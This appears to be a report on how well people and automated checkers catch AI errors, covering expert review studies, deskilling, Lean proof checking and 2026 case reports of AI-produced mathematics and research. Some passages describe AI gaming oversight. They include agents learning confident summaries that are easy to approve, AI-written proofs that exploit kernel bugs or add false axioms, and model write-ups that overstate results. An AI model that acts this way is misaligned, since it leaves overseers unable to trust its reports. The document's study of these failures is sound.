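Physicians in the heart-sound study had been led to trust the AI. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) instead warned experts that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify its work. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's ratings and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had secretly altered some of the AI's ratings by at least two points.

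The experts disagreed with the altered ratings 44% of the time and with correct ones 10% of the time. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. On a five-point scale, a four-point error means giving the best rating to something that deserves the worst, or the reverse.

If the AI is usually right, even a 10% rate of false alarms can make most of an expert's objections mistaken. For example, if 10 of the AI's 100 ratings are wrong, an expert with these rates would object to about four of the wrong ratings and nine of the right ones, and would miss five or six errors.

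Experts often recognised a bad AI rating without changing their own. They revised 21% of their ratings after seeing an altered AI rating, and 17% after seeing a correct one. They had already rated the videos themselves, so keeping their rating was often the right response to an AI error. The final ratings alone therefore don't show which of the AI's judgements the experts distrusted. Dong and colleagues suggest treating recorded disagreement as a signal that an item needs another review.

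Expertise can be narrow. The participants knew about teaching but not necessarily about biology. When a biology video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, all 12 experts accepted the explanation, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI flagged the mistake. The researchers had excluded planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video, so the 44% measures how well people checked ratings against the material in front of them. They would probably catch fewer errors that required knowledge of the subject.

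### What training adds

Neither study compared experts with laypeople. To find out what training contributes, researchers have to show the same AI errors to people with different amounts of training.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 trainee radiologists. Ten were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging placement. Each read 15 invented cases, which came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, and chose what to do next, such as ordering a biopsy or waiting for the next annual screening. For every case, some trainees saw a reasonable estimate and others saw one that was far off.

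| Trainees | Correct decisions with a reasonable estimate | Correct decisions with a misleading estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The advanced trainees recognised the misleading estimates. Their median confidence in the AI was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, while the early-stage trainees' confidence fell only from 4 to 3. This is good evidence that a few years of specialist training can make a large difference. However, participants read written descriptions of the scans, so they did not have to interpret images. The misleading estimates also differed from the reasonable ones by at least 33 percentage points, so anyone who knew what the described findings usually meant had a good chance of spotting them.

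Experience gave less protection in an earlier experiment with mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers resisted the wrong suggestions better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

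Training in how AI works did not prevent such mistakes either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to two groups and inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group. That group scored 76% and the other scored 90%, according to the physician Sam Ashoo in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026). Ashoo also describes a study in which junior clinicians found only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o and were no better at finding them when the stakes were higher.

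Scepticism can also lead experts to reject correct AI verdicts. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by recognising effort instead of talent. An AI gave the right verdict on 16 of every 20 examples. When it was wrong, the tutors also gave the wrong answer about 70% of the time, compared with about 80% for the online participants. But the tutors rejected more of its correct verdicts, so their overall accuracy with the AI was about 72%, compared with about 76% for the online participants and 80% for the AI alone.

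If both groups kept behaving this way, the tutors would be more accurate overall than the online participants only if the AI was wrong more than about 42% of the time. However, the study is a weak test of expertise because, after everyone had received the same short lesson on effective praise, the tutors were right 70% of the time without the AI and the online participants 71%. The tutors may simply have been more willing to disagree with the AI, without knowing more about the task.

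Similar behaviour appears among medical specialists. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looked for signs of cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet. Experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to switch from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one despite a correct suggestion from the AI. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, in which experts tend to discount even good advice and novices tend to follow even bad advice.

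### Citations that nobody looked up

Experts also let through errors that anyone could have caught. Language models sometimes invent references that look genuine. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case because the trial court had relied on two invented cases that neither a lawyer nor the judge had caught.

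Peer reviewers miss invented references too. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) reports that about one in 20 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, contained at least two probably fabricated references. Some peer reviews may also involve little human expertise. Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote the full text of 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another AI conference.

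People can check whether a reference exists by searching for it, without specialist training. Ashoo separates this step from two harder ones: checking that the AI has interpreted its sources correctly and that its conclusion follows from all of them together. A clinician who does both may have to read the studies and reconstruct the whole argument, so it is unclear how much work the AI has saved. Software could look up every reference, leaving experts more time for the harder steps.

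Lack of time can make even skilled reviewers less careful. Naito cites research on patent examiners who received fewer hours per application after a promotion. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if AI keeps increasing the workload. In Naito's model, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by 2.6 years if the workload grows by 30% a year.

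### Losing the skill to check

Experts who can catch an AI's errors today may lose that ability after years of relying on it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial automation in the 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. When a machine takes over routine work, the operator has to watch a system that usually works and step in when it fails in an unfamiliar way. People are bad at watching for long periods, and the failures are often the most difficult cases. The operator also no longer does the routine work that kept their skills fresh.

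Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated system learned the work by hand, so the system is "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have" (quoted in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, 2026). The same could happen in radiology. A specialist who read thousands of scans before using AI knows what a missed tumour looks like, but a trainee who has always seen the AI's markings may never learn to search an unmarked scan thoroughly.

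Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and ask people to approve some of them. They argue that people who approve one request after another stop reading closely and get less practice at the work itself, while newcomers may never learn it. If developers then train agents on people's approvals, the agents can learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which weakens the checking further. Mitchell and colleagues sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, so its argument depends on how well those studies support it.

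The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. It also did not measure how well doctors caught the AI's mistakes, but a doctor who finds fewer growths alone will probably also notice fewer of those that the AI misses.

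Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools, such as explanations of the AI's decisions or fuller records of its actions, could partly solve the problem. But they point out that explanations can be wrong, and that checking them requires the skills that people are losing. No interface can cure the fatigue of a long session either. They recommend that organisations have people regularly do the work without AI, rotate them between assisted and unassisted tasks, and plant known errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention.

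Aviation already has rules of this kind. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a US regulation requiring airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. But the colonoscopy study suggests that some practice may not be enough. After they started using AI, the Polish doctors still did some examinations without it, and their detection rate in those examinations fell.

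Mitchell and colleagues also recommend having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This did not make the physicians in the heart-sound study more accurate, though Schlicker and colleagues think it might help preserve diagnostic skill over a longer period. Any regular unaided work takes up expert hours that the AI was supposed to save, so an organisation has to include those hours when it budgets for AI-assisted checking.

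### When catching an error takes an expert

Experts are most clearly needed when an AI has overlooked something that only a trained person would recognise. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* gives an example from children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. At least five radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76, including 52 where the AI had missed a fracture. A layperson would have had little chance of noticing those fractures on the X-rays. These figures leave out any errors that most of the radiologists shared with the AI, so they don't show what proportion of its mistakes the group caught.

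People therefore need expertise to catch some AI errors, such as an unreported fracture, but not others, such as an invented court case. Expertise was not enough in any of these fields, because people with the relevant training still deferred to the AI, overlooked its mistakes or failed to check. A hospital or company that relies on expert review needs to measure how many errors its own reviewers catch.

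## Formal proof and automated checkers in place of experts

A proof checker applies the same rules to every step of every proof, while expert reviewers miss errors when they are tired, short of time or too ready to trust the AI. In 2026, a proof checker confirmed proofs of two famous theorems written by AI agents. The proofs ran to millions of lines, far more than anyone could read. People still have to judge whether the proved statement means what they think it means.

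### How a proof checker works

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is always even. They first define an even number as one that equals k + k for some whole number k. The proof then takes two even numbers, a + a and b + b, and rearranges their sum into (a + b) + (a + b), which fits the definition. Lean's kernel checks that each step follows from a rule of logic, a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem, and that the proof establishes exactly the original statement.

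It doesn't matter where the proof came from. A language model could find it by guesswork and the kernel could still check it, just as anyone can check a sudoku that was filled in by guessing. A debate judge relies on an opponent to find the faulty step, but the kernel needs no opponent because it checks every step.

Users still have to take some precautions. An unfinished proof may contain the command "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, and a dishonest author may add a false axiom. Lean's reference manual therefore recommends a series of increasingly strict checks. An early one lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which also reveals any use of "sorry". The manual recommends the strictest check for proofs that may be malicious, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. In this check, a person writes the statement in a separate file, and a tool called comparator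 rebuilds the proof in isolation, runs it through the kernel again and confirms that it proves exactly that statement.

Even then, users have to trust the kernel itself. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. The "disproof" exploited a bug in the kernel. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers as saying they released a fix one hour after receiving a bug report. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the bug could have let someone prove any statement, even with comparator. A week earlier, the developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to earlier notes from Lean (2026).

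Several programmers have written independent kernels, so that a false proof would have to get past more than one program. Nanoda, a kernel written in the programming language Rust, did not have the bug that Kumar found. But Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes another kernel, written in Lean itself so that people can prove that parts of it are correct. This work takes expertise in proof assistants, but a few specialists can do it for everyone who uses Lean, whether they work in number theory, chemistry or banking.

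### A specification that accepts the wrong program

A statement can be wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* gives an example. A developer wants a function that takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and returns True if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. They ask an AI for an assertion, a condition that the function's result must satisfy, so that they can review one line of code instead of the whole program. The AI's assertion requires that either the result is False, or the list contains two unequal numbers that differ by less than the threshold.

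Suppose the list is [1.0, 1.0] and the threshold is 0.5. The two numbers differ by 0, so a correct program returns True. But the assertion requires two unequal numbers, so it rejects the correct result. The AI compared the numbers' values when it should have compared their positions in the list. The database query about pet owners had a similar fault, since it treated two students called Alice as one.

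The assertion also accepts bad programs. A program that always returns False satisfies it for every list, including [1.0, 1.2], where the right answer is True. Someone could prove this in Lean, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof. A correct specification would require the result to be True exactly when two different positions in the list hold numbers that differ by less than the threshold.

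To find out how often people notice such mistakes, the researchers asked 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge whether assertions that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written for a series of short functions were correct. As described earlier, these programmers missed about half of the incorrect assertions without being any less confident. Only 17.6% recognised an incorrect assertion for the function in the example, and 10% did for a function that lists the items two lists have in common, where the mistake also involved duplicates.

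Explanations in plain English did not improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation. More experienced programmers did no better than others. Participants who caught an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who accepted it spent 97 seconds.

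Newer models probably write fewer incorrect assertions, but that doesn't make the remaining ones easier to spot. The functions were also very short, and specifications for real software are usually much longer. In a follow-up study, ten programmers thought aloud while they judged five assertions each. They generally did well when they could match each part of the assertion to a phrase in the function's description. Matching phrases doesn't help much with [1.0, 1.0], because "any two numbers" in the description could refer to values or positions. Software that ran the assertion on a few small lists could show the mistake even to someone who can't program, much as the tiny databases did for Codex's queries.

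### Translating mathematics into Lean

Mathematicians face the same problem when AI translates their questions into a formal language. AxiomProver, a system from the startup Axiom Math, takes a problem in ordinary English, translates it into Lean and looks for a proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). If the translation is wrong, the system may prove something other than what was asked. A careless translation may even be vacuous, or true only because it applies to nothing. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such numbers.

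*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes how such errors arose when AI agents translated a logic textbook. The agents often missed assumptions introduced many pages earlier, and in one long definition they left out a condition at the very end. Such conditions usually restrict when you can generalize from one case to all cases. For example, you may conclude that something holds for every x only if you proved it without assuming anything about x. Without this condition, you could assume that x is even and conclude that every number is even.

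Earlier checks had missed that a definition lacked a condition. The agents then kept failing to prove a later theorem and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert could trace the failure to the definition and restore the missing condition. In this case the failed proof was at least a warning. If a definition is too loose, later theorems can become easier to prove, so the agents make good progress and nobody has a reason to recheck the definition.

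Researchers usually test AI translators by comparing their output with a reference translation that they treat as correct, but the reference can also be wrong. Two of the five case studies in *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) turned out to involve mistakes in the reference.

AI also has trouble choosing definitions that other people can build on. Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, studied a mostly AI-written proof of a theorem in algebraic geometry. Lean accepted the first version in full, but an expert reviewer found serious problems with its definitions and thought some of its theorems were not general enough. The agents revised the proof, and an expert reviewed it again. The agents had responded well to specific comments that a computer could check, but were still poor at choosing definitions. Since Lean had already accepted the first version, only the expert's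 comments showed the agents what was wrong with it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, several mathematicians spent months checking it. After two months, one of them asked a question that exposed a gap, and Wiles took a year to repair it.

In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that a team of Claude agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem but no other mathematics, though they occasionally suggested what to work on next.

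A person has to check that one line, which mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. Anthropic's researchers also used comparator to confirm that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a separate reference file. The project then used this result to derive the version of the theorem that human mathematicians had already written in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The researchers also checked the whole proof with both nanoda and Lean's own kernel.

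The proof includes 29,511 intermediate theorems, many about objects that only specialists understand. Nobody had to check that these theorems were stated as intended. The agents could not have proved a false one, and if a true one had been weaker than intended, either it would still have been strong enough for the next step or the kernel would have rejected that step. The agents did check one another's statements, but mainly to avoid wasting time on false ones. On the last day, one agent found a counterexample to a statement that another had approved.

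This protection does not extend to the intermediate results. The proof includes several famous theorems, each proved only for the case the argument needed, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. A mathematician who wanted to reuse one would have to understand exactly which case the agents had proved. The code is also hard to read, and about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word.

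The agents also relied heavily on earlier expert work. They followed a published account of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from two existing Lean projects. One of these, led by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London, is funded until 2029 and aims to produce a proof that people can read and reuse. Buzzard reviewed Anthropic's proof and told the company that the same techniques could reduce referees' workload and help check mathematics written by AI.

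### The classification of finite simple groups

The classification of finite simple groups is a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Around 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematical work. The 31 include Ilin and Nugent, who had found AI agents poor at choosing definitions.

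People had more to do here than in the Fermat project, partly because the published proof contained errors. Most were minor, such as misprints in tables, but 34 required more substantial changes. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, a key claim in a 1986 proof of the theorem was false. Formal checking exposed this mistake after 40 years in print, but Axiom's team still sought specialist help, and repaired the proof with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the leading experts on the classification.

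The statement is also much harder to check than Fermat's. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. To confirm that the Lean version matches this, a reader needs enough training in group theory to understand the formal definition of every family and every exception. If one definition accidentally covered too many groups, Lean could accept a proof of a weaker theorem. Axiom's mathematicians could judge these definitions, and outside group theorists can examine them too because the company has published the code with a map of the proof and its sources.

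Another Axiom project, *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, makes this kind of comparison easier. It is a translation of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, and every Lean declaration links to the passage it translates, so a specialist can compare the two without searching for the source. A complete comparison of the 16 million lines of code would still take a very long time.

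### Proofs that experts also read

For a new result, people may want both a formal proof and an expert's opinion. In November 2026, an AI system run by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about the limits of quantum computers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who posed it with Andris Ambainis, reported in the post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof had been verified in Lean and that human experts had also read and understood it. Because of the Lean verification, the experts did not have to search for invalid steps, but they still had to read the proof to understand why the conjecture is true.

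Many other AI-written proofs have had less scrutiny. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, warns that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on this code. A sign error had already led to the retraction of three of the papers without Lean code. Lean is very good at catching errors of that kind, but the code attached to a paper may contain an extra axiom or prove a slightly different theorem. Software can find extra axioms, but comparing the Lean theorem with the paper's main claim takes someone who understands both.

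### Verified software

A proof can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried. For example, ten AI agents wrote a file-compression program called lean-zip and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file smaller than a gigabyte. This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't fully describe a compression program, because a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it without saving any space.

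kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an attempt to break lean-zip. The author removed the proofs and documentation, so that nothing would suggest that the code was verified, and had a Claude agent attack it. In more than 105 million automated trials, Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is impressive because such errors have troubled compression programs for decades.

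Claude found two bugs outside the code that the agents' proofs covered. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads the headers of ZIP archives. A 156-byte file whose header vastly overstated the amount of data inside could make the program run out of memory. The other was in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program uses when it runs, and it could let data overflow into the wrong part of memory.

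A security engineer would probably have asked what happens when a file's stated size is wrong. Somebody has to think of that question before anyone can prove the answer, so experience of how programs fail still helps people decide what to verify. Users also need to know which parts of a product the proofs cover. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reported five vulnerabilities in cryptographic software from CE Labs, a company that uses formal verification. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Even if the company is right, a customer told only that the software was verified might have expected it to be free of such flaws.

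### Tests as checkers

Most programs have tests instead of proofs. A test runs the program on a particular input and compares the result with the expected one, so a set of tests is a partial specification. AI agents can run tests without help and revise their code until it passes, which makes tests a low-effort substitute for human review. But incorrect code can easily pass them. For example, many of the AI-written changes to Django in the earlier code-review study passed the standard tests but failed a stricter check.

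In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared tests with the judgement of people who know a project well. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of attempts, but none of the solutions the researchers reviewed was good enough to accept without changes. Common problems included inadequate tests and documentation and poorly organised code.

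A larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, followed in 2026. Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed AI-written code that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. They would have rejected about half of it, even after the researchers allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The code came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The models also had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human programmer normally would.

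Some of the maintainers' objections could become automatic checks, such as rules about formatting. Others are harder to write down in advance, as when a maintainer rejects a working change because it duplicates code elsewhere or will make a planned feature harder to add. Tests can therefore reduce the number of changes an expert has to read, since code that fails them is rarely worth reviewing. But passing the tests is a much less reliable reason to accept code without review.

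AI can write the tests too, but then the tests and the program may reflect the same misunderstanding. A model that doesn't count two equal numbers as a close pair could write a faulty function and then a test that expects False for [1.0, 1.0], which the function would pass. A second model might catch the mistake, though models from different companies often make the same errors. A person who wrote down the expected answer before seeing the program would provide a more independent check, and in this example would need to know only what the function is for.

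### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes applying formal verification to what AI systems do in the physical world. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides either a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is accurate, or an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

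If an AI controlled an insulin pump, the world model would describe how insulin and food change a patient's blood sugar, and the specification might require blood sugar to stay above a dangerous level. The verifier would look for a proof that the AI's doses always meet this requirement. If the world model left out exercise, which also lowers blood sugar, the proof could be valid and the patient could still collapse after a run. A diabetes specialist would probably notice the omission, but a proof checker couldn't, because it only checks whether the proof holds for the model.

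In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, and its conclusion holds in the world only as far as the underlying model and measurements are accurate. He doubts that anyone will soon have models of biology or human society good enough to support strong guarantees against the most serious AI risks. No one can prove that a drug is safe for people the way engineers can prove that a sorting program works, so medicine relies on trials. Law has a related difficulty because standards such as "reasonable care" have no agreed formal definition.

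Supporters can reply that the proposal can work with an imperfect model. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for probabilities, so a world model can include uncertainty about how a patient will react and the verifier can still limit the risk of harm. A model can also be deliberately cautious, for instance assuming that the patient might start running at any moment. The specification doesn't have to capture everything people value, because ruling out certain serious harms would be useful. Developers could begin with narrow tasks whose physics is well understood, and AI could help them build and test the models.

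These replies make the proposal more plausible for an insulin pump than for a general medical adviser, but they don't remove the need for specialists. They still have to decide which harms to rule out and whether the range of uncertainty is wide enough, and an overly cautious model may block useful treatment. If the AI proposes the world model, they also have to judge whether it omits a factor such as exercise. Experiments can expose some omissions, but only under the conditions experimenters think to test.

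Narrow guarantees could still save a lot of expert time. A pharmacologist could set the maximum safe dose of a drug for each body weight, and programmers could then prove that a hospital's software never orders more. Nobody would have to check each order for an overdose, though a doctor would still have to decide whether the patient needed the drug.

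## Case reports: who found the errors in research done by AI

AI systems now produce research results that often can't be checked against a known answer. In several cases from 2026, the expertise needed to check a result depended more on its form than on how hard it had been to find. People confirmed the answer to an 87-year-old question overnight with a short calculation, while specialists took days to assess two AI-written papers that were not innovative.

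### A counterexample that anyone can recompute

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the company's model Claude Fable. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take, say, three numbers and calculate three new ones from them by adding, subtracting and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume around each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map sends neighbouring points to different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map sends any two points to different places, and another polynomial map can reverse it.

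Refuting the Jacobian conjecture takes one map and two calculations, which the mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. In the first calculation, the checker differentiates each of the map's three formulas with respect to each of the three inputs, arranges the nine derivatives in a 3×3 matrix and computes its determinant. The determinant could have had more than a thousand terms, but everything cancels except the constant −2.

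The second calculation compares where the map sends different points. One of the map's formulas is (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy). At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), the first term is −13/16 and the second is 9/16, so the result is −1/4. The other two formulas give 0, so the map sends this point to (−1/4, 0, 0). It also sends (−1, 3/2, 13/2) and (0, 0, −1/4) there. Because the map sends three different points to the same place, it has no inverse.

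A student who has taken university calculus could do all this by hand, and algebra software does it almost at once. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, and that it had already passed a check in Lean when Kevin Buzzard woke up in London. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it independently in Isabelle, another proof assistant.

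None of these checks required knowing why the counterexample works, which mathematicians worked out afterwards. The map essentially multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, although this is hard to see from its formula. A cubic polynomial with three different linear factors can be written as such a product in three ways, so three points have the same image. Finding this explanation took expertise, but disproving the conjecture did not depend on it.

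A claimed proof of the same conjecture was much harder to check. It concerned maps of two variables, a case that is still open despite many claimed proofs. The mathematician Mel Hochster spent about 100 hours checking every detail and wrote that the proof was correct, in an announcement that Agol (2004) forwarded in *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*. The proof had a flaw, which its author was still trying to repair just over a year later, according to a comment on Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture*.

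### A short proof that needed the right specialists

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the maximum to grow barely faster than n. The model proved that some arrangements have at least n to the power 1 + ε such pairs, for a fixed ε above zero.

This is also a counterexample, but nobody can check it by plotting the points and measuring the distances. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. For the extra factor to reach even 2, n would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. A checker therefore has to follow the argument that such arrangements exist.

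Nine mathematicians verified the proof and wrote comments on it. The proof depends on algebraic number theory, particularly on infinite sequences of ever larger number systems called class field towers. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine and a leading expert in combinatorics, wrote that he lacked the background to assess it in detail. OpenAI had asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew about these towers. Litt had little experience with the unit distance problem but soon became convinced that the solution was correct. Checking the proof required expertise in the model's methods more than in the problem's field, so someone had to recognise those methods before choosing a reviewer.

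Another of the nine, Victor Wang, thought the check had gone smoothly because the argument fits into a few pages and requires only a first or second graduate course in number theory. With a longer proof, people might have been less willing to spend time on the details. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version that takes two earlier theorems as given. The researchers compared the statements of both theorems with their published sources by hand.

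The nine mathematicians found the proof valid but noticed other shortcomings. Melanie Matchett Wood pointed out that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work, and Will Sawin saw that a single prime number was enough where the model had used many. Someone who could only confirm that each step followed from the last would probably have missed both points.

### When the experts' answers were wrong

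Checking an AI's numerical answer is easy if a specialist has already worked out the correct one. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from physicists, nearly all designed to have numerical answers that are hard to guess. One contributor needed about a day to produce an answer by adapting an earlier calculation, after which marking an AI's attempt only required comparing numbers.

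GPT-6 Astra, working alone with access to the web, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of less than $3 each. At first the researchers thought it had got several others wrong too. When they looked more closely and consulted the physicists, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. Once the physicists corrected these, Astra's answer was right in each of these disputed cases.

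Astra's answers differed from the answer key, which showed that there was a mistake, but it took specialists to establish who had made it. A layperson with the answer key would have marked Astra wrong. Comparing answers also can't reveal an error that Astra and the physicist both made, because nobody has a reason to recheck answers that agree.

The weaker models made some mistakes that Chandra and colleagues think an expert would have spotted easily. In a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, two models used formulas from a paper on a five-dimensional one without adapting them. Anyone with the answer key could tell that the final number was wrong, but a reader without it would have to know that the formulas, which are correct in the original paper, do not apply to this problem.

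### Analyses that ran but made no sense

Scientific software can finish without an error message and still produce a meaningless result. In *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed*, Thareja, Ruth and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to repeat published experiments in computer networking, molecular simulation and genomics. FABRIC is a network of computing sites that researchers can reserve.

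The genomics study, about how a bacterium copes with stress, has ten stages of analysis. Claude wrote all 27 scripts and set up the software. But it chose unsuitable statistical tests, misdescribed what groups of genes do, and ran some analyses on reduced datasets, which made the results statistically meaningless. A biologist corrected these mistakes and also had to explain which data each script needed, because the original study had no file recording the order of the steps. Thareja and colleagues think that without the biologist's expertise, people would probably have accepted several of the errors as valid results.

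Experts also had to interpret differences from the published findings. In the original study, one strain of the bacterium diverged most from the others on one measure, but in the rerun a different strain did. The researchers attributed this to missing data for a third strain, not to a mistake in either analysis. Claude could calculate that a result was 15% off, but could not judge whether the difference came from new hardware or meant that the reproduction had failed.

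The team estimates that the genomics work took about 10 hours of a researcher's time with AI and would have taken about 60 without it. The people who ran the AI-assisted version based the 60-hour figure on their memory of similar past work, so the team treats the saving as only a rough indication. The checkers were also unusually well qualified, since researchers who co-wrote the original genomics paper reviewed the reproduced results.

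A good measurement can replace some of this judgement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which leading models tried to invent a new method for training AI. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-invented method that the models had never seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments costing thousands of dollars.

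The models' write-ups overstated these results. Anyone who has the scores for both methods can see this without understanding either technique, but a reader with only the write-up would have to know how large a gain to expect or repeat the experiments. Choosing a fair human method for comparison also required people who knew the field.

### Two papers that their original authors rejected

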